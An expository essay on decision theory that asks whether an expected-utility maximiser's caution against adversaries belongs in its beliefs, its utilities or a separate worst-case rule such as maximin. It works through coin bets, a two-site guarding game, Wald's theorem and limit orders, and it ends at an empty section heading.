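# Can an expected-utility maximiser's caution against adversaries be built into its utility function?

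## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. The standard answer is expected utility theory. The agent gives each possible outcome a number for how much it values it, weights the numbers by how probable the outcomes are under each act, and picks the act with the highest weighted average. A Bayesian agent does this with a single probability distribution, which it revises by Bayes' rule, shifting weight towards the hypotheses that made the evidence likely.

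A number of theorists have concluded that an agent facing an adversary, such as a gambler facing a cheat, needs a decision rule based on the worst case rather than the average. Nate Soares, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed. In the LessWrong post *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares (2014) argued that anyone who seems to need another rule has put the label "utility" on the wrong thing. He wrote that Bayesian agents "naturally grow defensive as they learn that the world is adversarial", and that "caution can be written into the utility numbers".

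An expected-utility maximiser can be cautious through its beliefs or through its utilities, and it can have either kind of caution without the other. Caution through belief means that the agent acts on a belief that an adversary may be at work. For example, it turns down a bet on a coin because it suspects the person offering the bet has weighted the coin. Caution through utility means that the agent rates some outcomes as very bad. It turns down the same bet, on a coin it believes to be fair, because it cannot afford to lose. The rival view is that some sensible caution is neither of these and needs its own rule.

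### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) introduces the vocabulary with an omelette. A cook can add one more egg, which may be rotten. Adding it and leaving it out are the acts. The egg's being fresh or rotten is the state, the thing the cook is uncertain about. Act and state together produce an outcome: a large omelette, a ruined one, or (if she leaves the egg out) a small one whatever the state. Write f for an act, s for a state, f(s) for the outcome of the act in that state, p for the agent's probabilities and u for its utilities. Then

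EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)), summed over all states s,

and the agent chooses the act for which this is highest.

The utilities come from the cook's preferences. We can set the utility of the large omelette at 1 and that of the ruined one at 0. The utility of the small omelette is then the probability q at which she doesn't care whether she gets it for certain or takes a gamble that yields the large omelette with probability q and the ruined one otherwise. If q is 0.8, she should add the egg only when she thinks it more than 80% likely to be fresh. Her preferences fix the utilities except for their scale and zero point, so any other pair of numbers would have served as long as the large omelette got the bigger one. Similarly, multiplying a Celsius reading by 9/5 and adding 32 gives the same temperature in Fahrenheit.

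This affects what Soares's phrase can mean. If an agent gives an outcome very low utility, it would accept a gamble that risks that outcome only if the outcome were very unlikely. An agent has such utilities only if its preferences are consistent in certain ways. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated axioms for gambles with known chances in 1944, and Leonard Savage stated axioms for acts whose probabilities are the agent's own in 1954. If an agent's preferences satisfy either set of axioms, they match the maximisation of expected utility for some u (and, in Savage's case, some p). Under one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, states in which two acts have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. Cautious agents who depart from expected utility usually violate this principle.

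The usual way to put caution into u is diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Suppose an agent's utility for money is its square root. A guaranteed $100 has a utility of 10. An even chance of $220 or nothing has an expected utility of about 7.4, even though it pays $110 on average. The agent therefore takes the $100 while still maximising expected utility.

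People can also play safe for reasons that a curved utility function doesn't capture. The same encyclopedia entry describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin flip between two cups and none. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but won't give up a guaranteed minimum without a very good upside. Expected utility theory has to describe both with the same kind of curve. That is fine if utility only summarises choices. But if utility is supposed to measure how much a person wants the coffee, the curve misdescribes the second drinker, and writing caution into the utility numbers seems only to record the drinker's choices.

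### Rules for the worst case

Maximin is the bluntest of the alternatives. It ignores probabilities and picks the act whose worst outcome is best:

choose f to maximise the minimum, over all states s, of u(f(s)).

The statistician Abraham Wald defended a rule of this kind in 1950 for problems where the experimenter has no prior distribution or doesn't know it. Economists call that condition Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk, where the odds can be measured. According to *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, regulators are tempted to use maximin when they can list a policy's bad outcomes but don't know how likely they are, though the rule has serious problems. For example, if a coin comes up heads 99 times in 100, a maximin agent still refuses to stake 50 cents on heads for a return of $1.10, because tails is possible.

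Most of the serious competition to expected utility therefore comes from a milder rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a person who has "too little information to form a prior". Such a person works with a set C of distributions, all of which she regards as possible, and judges each act by the distribution in C that is worst for it:

choose f to maximise the minimum, over all p in C, of Σ p(s) · u(f(s)).

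This is maxmin expected utility. It reduces to ordinary expected utility when C contains a single distribution, and to maximin when C contains every possible distribution. The interesting cases lie in between, so it matters a great deal who decides what goes into C.

*Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (Gärdenfors and Sahlin 2012, a reprint of their 1982 paper) argues against the doctrine that one probability measure can represent what a decision-maker knows. In its best-known example, a bettor considers three tennis matches. In the first, she knows the players well and knows they are evenly matched. In the second, she knows nothing about either player. In the third, she has heard that one player is far stronger, but not which one. She would give each player a one-half chance in every match, so a Bayesian who uses only those chances rates the three even-money bets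 alike. Yet it seems sensible to bet only on the first match. Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed that the bettor grade probability distributions by how reliable her information makes them, discard those below a threshold she chooses, and apply maxmin expected utility to the rest. A critic may reasonably find it too convenient that she chooses the threshold herself.

### A coin of unknown bias

Soares took the following case from a conversation with a defender of the maxmin rule. An agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. It is offered two bets, each costing 50 cents and paying $1.10 if won. One wins on heads and the other on tails. For now, we measure utility in cents. The heads bet is worth 0.5 × 110 − 50 = 5 cents if the chance of heads is 0.5, and 0.4 × 110 − 50 = −6 cents if it is 0.4.

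| Act | Chance of heads 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads bet only | −6 | +5 | +16 | −6 |
| Tails bet only | +16 | +5 | −6 | −6 |
| Both bets | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maxmin agent refuses either bet on its own but accepts the two together, because one of them must win and the agent makes a net profit of 10 cents whatever happens.

A Bayesian who values every cent equally and assigns one fixed probability to heads would not behave like this. The heads bet is worth taking if that probability is above 5/11 (about 0.455), and the tails bet is worth taking if it is below 6/11 (about 0.545). Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so the Bayesian always wants to take at least one bet.

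A defender of Soares can respond by dropping either assumption. If the agent's opinion is not fixed, the agent may treat the offer itself as evidence, since a stranger who offers only the heads bet may know that the coin favours tails. A Bayesian with that suspicion refuses each bet when it is offered alone but accepts the two together, as the maxmin agent does.

We can also drop the assumption that every cent has equal value. Soares raises the price of each bet to $1,000,000 and the payout to $2,000,001. Losing a million dollars would ruin most people, so they refuse either bet alone, but they accept both together for a certain gain of one dollar. Soares concludes that "dollars aren't utility", and at those stakes he is surely right.

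At 50 cents the same explanation is very hard to believe. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that an expected-utility maximiser who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. His reasoning also applies to the coin. With the chance of heads at one half, the heads bet is an even gamble between losing 50 cents and gaining 60. An agent who refuses it must value the 60 cents above its present wealth no more than the 50 cents below. Since each cent is worth less than the one before, the top cent of that $1.10 range can be worth at most five sixths of the bottom one. If the agent refuses at every level of wealth, the value of an extra cent falls by at least a sixth with each further $1.10. By the time the agent is $11 richer,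 an extra cent is worth less than a sixth of what it was, and nobody values money that way. The curvature of utility therefore can't explain steady caution over small change, which has to come from belief or from a different rule.

Another candidate for the different rule comes from Truman Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, in which the agent stays with the status quo unless the alternative is better under every distribution in the set. Bewley describes the result as an aversion to uncertainty "distinct from the usual risk aversion". Faced with the two coin bets, his agent does what the maxmin agent does, but the two agents differ if they already hold the heads bet. The maxmin agent would pay up to 6 cents to be rid of it. Bewley's agent keeps it, because the bet is a good one if the chance of heads is 0.6.

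### Who the adversary is

The term "adversary" covers parties with quite different powers, and what counts as sensible caution depends on which kind the agent faces. In a modified version of the example, the agent must take exactly one of the bets, and an adversary can set the coin's chance of heads anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

If the adversary weights the coin without knowing the agent's choice, the agent can protect itself by tossing a fair coin of its own to decide between the heads bet and the tails bet. Its average gain is then 5 cents, however the adversary has weighted the coin.

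The defence fails if the adversary sees the agent's choice before weighting the coin. The adversary can then wait for the agent's toss and weight the coin against whichever bet the agent has taken, so the agent loses 6 cents on average. Maximin has this order of play built in, because the agent commits first and the worst state follows.

An adversary may also predict the agent's policy, its plan for what to do in each situation. Soares mentions a bookie who "scanned our brains" and returned two days later with tempting bets. If the agent predictably bets on heads, such a bookie can move first and do as well as if he had watched the agent choose. A private coin toss restores the 5 cents, provided he can foresee the plan but not the toss. His main advantage is that he chooses the offers, and can search the agent's plan for a situation in which it goes wrong. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024)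 similarly describes the bookie of the traditional betting arguments as someone who offers bets before and after information arrives, sees the information himself, and knows the agent's mistaken belief.

In much of the theoretical literature, the adversary is a device for calculation rather than a real person. Che, Li and Luo (2026) model learning from data of unknown quality as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The learner tries to minimise its regret, which is its shortfall from the best it could have done, while an adversarial "Nature" chooses the process that generates the data. Nature's best strategy is to make each observation less informative the more of them there are, with precision falling towards that of a useless signal at the rate 1/√n for n observations. The learner's regret then stays above zero even with unlimited data. There is no reason to expect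 an ordinary data source to degrade in step with the sample size. Whether an agent should guard against a source that does is a separate question from whether it should guard against a card sharp, and Soares's claim about belief is much easier to accept for the card sharp.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical proofs can establish which patterns of choice a formula can represent. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy five axioms exactly when the maxmin formula can reproduce those preferences using some utility function and some set of distributions. One axiom is a taste for hedging, meaning that if an agent rates two acts equally, it rates a mixture of them at least as highly. The coin bets fit this axiom, since a half share in each yields a certain 5 cents, while either bet alone has a lowest value of −6. But the theorem doesn't establish whether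 a reasonable agent would accept the axioms. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls it "objectively rational" to choose an act that does better under every distribution in the set, and "subjectively rational" to choose by the lowest expected utility. These are proposals about how to use the word "rational", and a reader can accept the mathematics without adopting them.

Thought experiments, such as the tennis matches, give direct evidence about what is reasonable, but only to the extent that people share the verdict. Arguments from sequences of choices are about whether an agent that follows a rule ends up worse off by its own standards, which can depend on how the agent plans ahead.

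Laboratory experiments show what people do and sometimes why. Most subjects prefer bets with known odds to those with unknown odds, but Chen found in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* that the preference reversed once nobody else knew the odds either. This is evidence that suspicion explains the usual choice, but it doesn't show how people should choose. Computer experiments show how well a program does against the opponents and disturbances its designers chose.

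## What a Bayesian does against an adversary in a single choice

A defender has one guard and two sites, a large one worth 3 and a small one worth 1. An attacker will strike one site, and the defender loses its value unless the guard is there.

| Her act | Loss if he strikes the large site | Loss if he strikes the small site |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the large site | 0 | 1 |
| Guard the small site | 3 | 0 |

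The game is zero-sum. Her losses are negative utilities, so minimising her largest loss is the same as maximin. Statisticians, who work with losses, call it minimax.

### An attacker who can't see the guard

Suppose first that the attacker has to choose without knowing where the guard is. If the defender always guards the large site, she can lose at most 1. If she always guards the small one, she can lose 3. She can improve on both by drawing lots. If she guards the large site with probability x, her expected loss is 3(1 − x) when he strikes the large site and x when he strikes the small one. Raising x lowers one of these figures and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

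3(1 − x) = x, which gives x = 3/4.

She then expects to lose 3/4 wherever he strikes. This is the minimax solution.

A Bayesian starts from her credence q that the adversary will strike the large site. Guarding the large site has an expected loss of 1 − q, and guarding the small one has an expected loss of 3q. She therefore guards the large site if q is above 1/4 and the small one if q is below. If q is 0.1, she guards the small site and expects to lose 0.3. It makes no difference to her whether she is confident in 0.1 or can't decide between 0 and 0.2, because only the average matters for a single choice. Gärdenfors and Sahlin objected to this indifference in their example of the tennis matches.

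When q is exactly 1/4, she expects to lose 3/4 whatever she does. With any other credence, one of the two acts has a lower expected loss than that. A credence of 1/4 in an attack on the large site is therefore the least favourable prior. The most harmful attacker strikes the large site only one time in four because, if he struck it more often, she would do best to keep the guard there all the time, and he would cause a smaller expected loss.

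The Bayesian has no reason of her own to draw lots. The expected loss from a lottery is an average of the expected losses from the two acts, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. If her credence is anything other than 1/4, the lottery is worse than taking the better act. If it is 1/4, she does equally well by drawing lots or by guarding either site for certain.

This changes if the attacker can predict her policy, as Soares's brain-scanning bookie could. Suppose the attacker knows her x but not which site the lottery will pick. He strikes the large site if x is below 3/4 and the small one if x is above 3/4. A Bayesian who is sure of this strictly prefers the 3/4 lottery, because her expected loss is 3/4, compared with 1 if she always guards the large site and 3 if she always guards the small one.

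She doesn't have to be sure that the attacker can predict her. Suppose that an attacker who can't would strike the large site with probability 0.1. The lottery has an expected loss of 3/4 against either kind of attacker. Always guarding the small site has an expected loss of 3 against an attacker who can predict her and 0.3 against one who can't. The lottery is the best policy if her credence that the attacker can predict her is above 1/6. So a Bayesian can have a good reason to randomise, but it has to come from a belief about what the attacker knows.

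### An attacker who watches

If the attacker sees the guard take up position before he strikes, drawing lots no longer helps her, as with the coin bets. She loses 1 if she guards the large site and 3 if she guards the small one.

The site the attacker strikes depends on what the agent does. This seems to be a problem for the expected utility formula, which uses the same probabilities for the states whichever act she is considering. We can solve it by redefining each state as a response function, which specifies what the attacker would do after each act open to her. With two acts and two sites, there are four such functions.

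| The attacker's response function | Loss if she guards the large site | Loss if she guards the small site |
|---|---|---|
| Strike the large site regardless | 0 | 3 |
| Strike the small site regardless | 1 | 0 |
| Strike whichever site is unguarded | 1 | 3 |
| Strike whichever site is guarded | 0 | 0 |

The defender's act determines which site the attacker strikes, but not which of these response functions he has. So she can hold an ordinary prior over the four functions, and the formula works as before. Her degree of belief that a hostile attacker is watching is the probability she gives to "strike whichever site is unguarded".

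Call that probability w, and suppose again that an attacker who isn't watching strikes the large site with probability 0.1. Her expected losses are

guard the large site: w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.9 = 0.9 + 0.1w

guard the small site: w × 3 + (1 − w) × 0.3 = 0.3 + 2.7w.

The two are equal when w = 0.6/2.6, or about 0.23, and above that she guards the large site. At w = 0.25, she thinks there is a 75% chance that nobody is watching, and that an attacker who isn't watching is nine times as likely to go for the small site as the large one. She still guards the large site because she would lose so much if she were wrong about the watcher. This is the sort of defensiveness Soares had in mind, and it requires only a prior and a table of losses.

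If w is 1, the expected loss of each act is its largest loss, so her choice is the maximin choice. The same is true in any decision problem if she gives probability 1 to the response function that maps each act to the worst state for that act. The expected utility of an act f is then the minimum of u(f(s)) over all s, which is the maximin formula.

Likewise, a Bayesian chooses as a maxmin expected utility agent does if she is certain that the adversary will answer each act with the worst distribution in the set C. In the case of the two coin bets, she is certain that the chance of heads will be 0.4 if she takes only the heads bet and 0.6 if she takes only the tails bet.

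In a single choice, then, whatever these rules recommend, some belief would lead an expected-utility maximiser to choose the same thing. That belief may not be reasonable, though. It is reasonable to think that a burglar may be watching the house. But if the cook with the omelette applied maximin to her eggs, she would be choosing as though an egg goes rotten because she has decided to use it, and she has no good reason to believe that.

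Beliefs of this form can justify more than caution. Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017), in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, consider players who predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place. They argue that such players can rationally form "action-dependent beliefs", in which my expectation of your act depends on my own, even when neither of us can see the other's move. With such beliefs, Bayesian players can rationalise outcomes that are better for both of them than a Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of acts where neither player would gain by changing only their own act. A theory that allows any prior over response functions rules out very little, so the priors have to be constrained by facts about what each player can see.

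It is also hard to say what the probabilities mean. Savage's method infers an agent's probabilities from her choices between many pairs of acts, including pairs that nobody will offer her. Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, takes up an objection from Marco Mariotti and Pierpaolo Battigalli that, in a game, changing one player's options to measure her beliefs about the others may change how they play. Battigalli suggested giving the player an imaginary clone who shares her beliefs and bets on how the others will play. The bets affect nobody else, so they reveal the player's probabilities without changing the others' play. Hammond uses this device to extend to games an argument that consistent choosers maximise expected utility.

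The defender's clone could bet on where the attacker will strike. A bet on his whole response function would be harder to settle, because only one site gets the guard and nobody learns what he would have done if the guard had been elsewhere. The defender's credence that he is watching therefore has to rest partly on other evidence, such as whether he has a camera on the gate.

### The minimax theorem and the complete class theorem

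The lowest loss the defender can guarantee and the highest expected loss that a prior can impose on her are both 3/4. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two values are equal under certain conditions.

Spohn (1982), in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, retells von Neumann's way into the problem. Compare the real game with one in which the player has to move first and the opponent sees the move, and with another in which the opponent has to move first. The player does at least as well in the real game as when moving first, and at most as well as when moving second. Without lotteries, the defender loses 1 if she moves first and nothing if she moves second, which leaves a wide gap. The theorem is that lotteries close it. Write L(x, y) for her expected loss when x is her lottery over acts and y is his. Then

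min over x of (max over y of L(x, y)) = max over y of (min over x of L(x, y)).

The equation holds when two players have exactly opposed interests, each has finitely many acts, and each can randomise. The player who moves second in these formulas sees the other's lottery but not its result. In the two-site game, both sides equal 3/4.

A graph shows the idea of one proof. Each of the defender's policies is a point whose first coordinate is her expected loss if the adversary strikes the large site and whose second is her expected loss if he strikes the small one. Guarding the large site is (0, 1), guarding the small site is (3, 0), and her lotteries form the line segment between these points. The region where both losses are below some number v doesn't reach the segment when v is small. As v increases, the region's corner first touches the segment at (3/4, 3/4), which is the lottery that guards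 the large site with probability 3/4.

The shaded region and the set of policies are both convex, meaning that each contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. When two convex sets don't overlap, we can always draw a line with one set on each side. Here it is the line

(1/4)a + (3/4)b = 3/4.

The coefficients are positive and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over the two targets, called the least favourable prior. No policy lies below the line, so no policy has an expected loss below 3/4 against an attacker who chooses targets with these probabilities. With more targets the drawing needs more dimensions, but the argument is the same.

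Abraham Wald used closely related ideas in statistics. A statistical procedure has a risk r(θ), which is its expected loss when the true state is θ. A Bayes solution minimises average risk under some prior. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), Wald showed that, "under some weak conditions", for any procedure there is a Bayes solution whose risk is no higher in any state. A statistician therefore loses nothing by considering only Bayes solutions. In the simplest case, there are finitely many states and acts, and the statistician can randomise. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions to ensure that the best procedures exist and that risks vary smoothly enough.

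The proof uses the same kind of drawing. We start with a policy that no other policy beats in every state, and shade all the points that are better than it in every state. No available policy lies in the shaded region, so a line through the policy's point separates the region from the available policies. The line's coefficients can't be negative, and scaled to add up to 1, they form a prior under which the policy is a best choice.

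Adding another act shows why randomisation matters here. Suppose a security firm offers the defender a patrol that covers both sites imperfectly, so that she expects to lose 0.8 wherever the attacker strikes. If she can't draw lots, maximin picks the patrol, because the worst-case losses from guarding a single site are 1 and 3. But if the attacker can't see what she does, no Bayesian would choose the patrol, whatever her prior, because guarding the better site under that prior has an expected loss of at most 0.75. If she can draw lots, the 3/4 lottery has a lower expected loss than the patrol wherever the attacker strikes, so maximin no longer picks the patrol. Howard Raiffa used a coin flip in much this way in 1961 to answer an argument for ambiguity aversion.

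If the attacker watches, the patrol becomes the better choice. He sees the result of the draw, so the lottery's expected loss is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5, while the patrol's is still 0.8. A Bayesian who is certain that the attacker watches therefore hires the patrol. So whether a cautious choice is optimal under some prior can depend on how we define the states.

### Preferences that differ and choices that agree

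In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, Kuzmics (2017) applied Wald's theorem to the debate over ambiguity. He found that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that violate expected utility, but "always chooses as if she was a subjective expected utility maximizer". This holds even for Wald's minimax rule.

In the two-site game, a minimax defender can make the same choice as a Bayesian even though she ranks the options differently. She ranks the 3/4 lottery strictly above guarding either site for certain, whereas no expected-utility maximiser ranks a lottery above every option it might select. If she only has to choose, she takes the lottery, which is also one of the best choices for a Bayesian whose credence is 1/4, so someone who saw only the choice couldn't tell the two apart.

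This gives Soares only limited support, for two reasons. First, the Bayesian with credence 1/4 is merely willing to accept the lottery, whereas the minimax defender insists on it. Second, we inferred the prior from the choice, whereas a real Bayesian would start with a prior and use it to choose. If the value of the large site rises from 3 to 9, for example, the minimax defender guards it with probability 9/10, and the prior that fits this choice puts probability 1/10 on an attack there. The credence we must ascribe to her falls from 1/4 to 1/10, even though she has learned nothing about the attacker.

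The mismatch can raise her expected loss. Suppose she defends two towns, one with sites worth 3 and 1 and the other with sites worth 9 and 1. The attacker will strike either the large site in both towns or the small site in both. If she applies minimax to each town separately, she expects to lose 3/4 in the first and 9/10 in the second, or 1.65 in total. If she instead tosses a fair coin in the first town and always guards the large site in the second, she expects to lose 1.5 whatever the attacker does. This joint plan is the minimax solution for the two towns taken together, and it is optimal under a single prior that gives probability 1/4 to an attack on the large sites. Wald's theorem applies to whatever the agent treats as one decision, so the agreement that Kuzmics describes depends on her treating the whole problem as one decision.

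### Known prices and limit orders

The best-known economic use of maxmin expected utility concerns people who stay out of the stock market, as most households do. On the standard theory, nearly everyone should trade at least a little. An investor who thinks a share is worth more than its price should buy some, and one who thinks it is worth less should sell some short (sell borrowed shares). James Dow and Sérgio Werlang offered an explanation in 1992 for why people don't trade.

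Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth either 1 or −1, and an investor cares only about average gains. If she gives probability β to the good outcome, the asset's expected value is 2β − 1. A Bayesian buys below that price and sells above it. For a maxmin investor whose β ranges from 1/4 to 3/4, the expected value ranges from −1/2 to 1/2. At a price of 0.2, she would lose on average by buying if β is 1/4 and by selling if β is 3/4, so she does neither. The same is true at every price between −1/2 and 1/2. A Bayesian with her attitude to risk would be willing to stay out only if the price were exactly 2β − 1.

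Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, pointed out that Dow and Werlang's investor already knows the price when she decides. Real investors can also place limit orders, which are advance instructions to buy or sell if the price reaches a certain level. If she had to give her instructions before seeing the price, she could copy her earlier behaviour by ordering a purchase below −1/2, a sale above 1/2, and no trade in between. Alternatively, she could order a purchase at any price below 0 and a sale at any price above it.

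The two orders differ only when the price is between −1/2 and 1/2. Suppose all prices in that range are equally likely and the price is independent of the final value. The new order buys half the time, at an average price of −1/4, and sells half the time, at an average price of 1/4. Since it buys as often as it sells, the expected final value cancels out, and she gains 1/4 on average whatever β is. The maxmin investor therefore prefers it to the order that stays out. It is also the order that a Bayesian with a β of 1/2 would place. The uncertain price randomises her choice, as the lots did for the defender, but it also means she buys when the asset is cheap and sells when it is expensive.

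*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022), the later version, has a much more general theorem. The investor may be unsure how prices relate to final values, and prices may carry information. The theorem assumes that she follows expected utility when the odds are known, and that she never chooses an order when another does better under every model she considers possible. It also assumes that either no single price has positive probability or she is not risk-loving. Then, for any order she chooses, there is some belief under which an expected-utility maximiser with the same utility function would choose it too. If her set of distributions is closed and convex, the belief can come from that set, so we don't have to ascribe an extreme opinion to her.

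The proof combines the two ideas already described. The counterpart of Wald's theorem here is David Pearce's lemma that an act is a best reply to some belief exactly when no lottery over acts does better in every case. Greinecker and Kuzmics then show that in their market a single order can do whatever a lottery over orders can do. Where prices vary continuously, the investor can use small differences in price in place of the lottery's randomness. Where they don't, she can trade the lottery's average amount at each price, which is at least as good for any investor who isn't risk-loving.

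The theorem also covers multiplier preferences, Bewley's rule, and a "smooth" model in which the investor averages over the possible distributions but gives extra weight to the bad ones. A smooth investor still trades, but very little. Suppose she thinks β equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4, has an ambiguity-aversion coefficient of 10, and sees a price of −1/4. She then buys about 0.11 units, according to the formula Greinecker and Kuzmics derive, while a risk-neutral Bayesian with the same average belief buys the full unit allowed. When the smooth investor is given limit orders, she too can choose only what some Bayesian would choose.

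None of this refutes Dow and Werlang's claim about an investor who faces a single price with no earlier stage. It also leaves open whether an investor who places her order before seeing the price would stick to it afterwards. If she expected to go back on it, she would value the order as a way of committing herself.

Greinecker and Kuzmics consider another kind of investor, who takes the worst case separately at each price and may refuse to trade at any price between −1 and 1. They note that a Bayesian can do the same if she believes that the asset's expected value at each price equals that price, that is, if she thinks the price already reflects everything there is to know about the asset. Her caution comes from this belief, which is a fairly ordinary one. It resembles the suspicion that a stranger who offers only the heads bet knows something about the coin.

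### Whether a Bayesian should play minimax

This leaves open which prior the defender should have. In a 1982 exchange in *Management Science*, *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey 1982) argued that a player should treat an opponent's move like any other uncertain event. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (Levi 1998) describes their position as being that no standard of Bayesian rationality determines the probabilities she should give to the opponent's moves. Whether he is rational, and whether he thinks she is, are empirical questions. If past raids suggest that he strikes the large site one time in ten, she should guard the small site and expect to lose 0.3. She has no reason to accept an expected loss of 0.75 for the sake of a guarantee.

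Kadane and Larkey added that, on this view, the distinction between zero-sum and other games loses its importance, and whether the game is played once or repeatedly matters more. This makes sense, because an opponent's hostility is just one piece of evidence about what he will do, and repeated play provides much more.

The game theorist John Harsanyi, himself a committed Bayesian, thought it was a mistake to ignore game theory's solutions. In his comment on *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Harsanyi (1982) replied that doing so "amounts to throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. If a clever attacker knows that the defender puts only 0.1 on an attack on the large site, he can work out that she will guard the small one, so he strikes the large one and she loses 3. She can't keep her credence at 0.1 if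 each side can follow the other's reasoning. The only stable combination is for her to put 1/4 on an attack on the large site and for him to expect her to guard it with probability 3/4. Harsanyi thought that such solutions were a useful guide to what to expect even from opponents who are not fully rational.

*Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Wang 2011) quotes a related objection from Roger Myerson. To predict the attacker, the defender has to imagine his reasoning, which includes his prediction of the choice she is still trying to make. In the two-site game, an attacker who thinks she places the guard at random strikes the large site, so she should guard it. If he foresees that, he strikes the small site, so she should guard that one. If he foresees that too, he strikes the large site, so she should guard the large site again.

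Wang doesn't accept that this forces the defender back to equilibrium. In Wang's thesis, a convoy commander chooses a route while insurgents choose where to place bombs. The commander assigns probabilities to their choices by modelling how they reason, including how they model the commander. Wang argues that minimax can be too pessimistic against opponents who are not perfectly rational. In the two-site game, if the attacker strikes the large site with probability 0.1, minimax loses 0.45 more on average than guarding the small site. But if he strikes the large site half the time, a defender who trusted the 0.1 estimate and guarded the small site loses 1.5 on average, twice the minimax loss.

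Spohn, writing as a strict Bayesian, found a gap in the argument for equilibrium. If game theory singles out exactly one act as rational for each player, and the players know the theory, then those acts must form an equilibrium, since otherwise someone would have a reason to deviate. But the argument doesn't show that the theory can single out one act, and it may only be able to narrow the options. Spohn also complained that theorists accepted maximin in some situations and not in others without a principle for deciding which. Response functions supply much of what he wanted, because they let us derive maximin from expected utility whenever the agent is sure that the worst response will follow.

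Kadane and Larkey seem to be right that expected utility theory allows a credence of 0.1, and Harsanyi seems to be right that this credence is foolish to hold about an opponent who can work it out. But Harsanyi's argument supports only the credence of 1/4, and a defender with that credence is indifferent between the lottery and guarding either site. To give her a positive reason to choose the lottery, he would have to add that the attacker can predict her policy.

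Later theorists, especially Robert Aumann, tried to build Harsanyi's point into the priors by assuming that the players share a common prior and commonly believe each other to be rational. Larrouy and Lecouteux object that theorists then construct the priors from the equilibrium they are supposed to explain, so these priors give a player no practical advice. Lecouteux's *Bayesian game theorists and non-Bayesian players* (2018) calls them "a mere mathematical artefact". The same complaint applies to the prior that Wald's theorem assigns to a minimax defender. She can't use it to decide, because we can compute it only once she has chosen.

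## When learning makes a Bayesian defensive

The defender moves her guard to the large site once she thinks it more than about 23% likely that the attacker is watching. Soares claimed that a Bayesian reaches such a threshold on her own as evidence comes in. To test this, suppose the attacker strikes once a night, both sites are restocked each morning, and the defender's initial credence that he is watching is 1%. As before, a watching attacker always strikes the unguarded site, and one who isn't watching strikes the large site with probability 0.1.

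### Two losses before the guard moves

If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the attacker is watching, she expects to lose about 0.33 by guarding the small site and 0.90 by guarding the large one, so she guards the small one. An attacker who is watching would then certainly strike the large site, while any other attacker would strike it one time in ten. If he strikes the large site, Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds that he is watching by 10.

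| Strikes on the large site | Odds that he is watching | Credence | Site she guards next | Lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | Small | 0 |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% | Small | 3 |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% | Large | 6 |

From the third night she loses 1 a night, the least anyone can lose to a watcher. Soares is right about this attacker, even for a defender with a low prior. Each loss multiplies the odds by 10, so if she had started at one in a million, she would have moved the guard after six losses.

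She moves the guard later if she plans ahead. If the attacker isn't watching, she loses an extra 0.6 a night by guarding the large site. She discovers the mistake only when he strikes that site while the guard is there, which takes ten nights on average, so she loses about 6 in total. If he is watching, she loses an extra 2 by keeping the guard on the small site for one more night. When her credence that he is watching is 50%, she expects to lose 3 by moving the guard now and 1.3 by waiting one more night. With many nights ahead of her, she therefore waits, takes a third loss, and moves the guard when her credence is 91%.

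This is tolerable only because she can recover from the losses. If the large site is irreplaceable, the first strike on it raises her credence in an adversary to 9%, but too late to protect it. A Bayesian who knows this in advance has to rely on her utilities. Let V be the loss from a strike on the large site, with the small site still worth 1. At a credence of 1%, she guards the large site from the first night if V is above about 8.3. With no suspicion, she would do so if V were above 9. Nearly all of her caution therefore comes from the size of the loss rather than from suspicion of an adversary.

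A prior of zero is worse than a low one because multiplying it by ten still gives zero. A defender who has ruled out a watcher therefore guards the small site for ever and loses 3 every night. After ten nights, she has seen events that she gave a one in ten billion chance of happening, but she has no other hypothesis to which Bayes' rule could shift weight.

Even a positive prior on a watcher may not help the Bayesian. Suppose she is certain that no watcher would ever strike the guarded small site, and a watcher strikes it on the first night to fool her. Her credence that he is a watcher drops to zero, and from then on he can take the large site every night.

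### Opponents who are learning too

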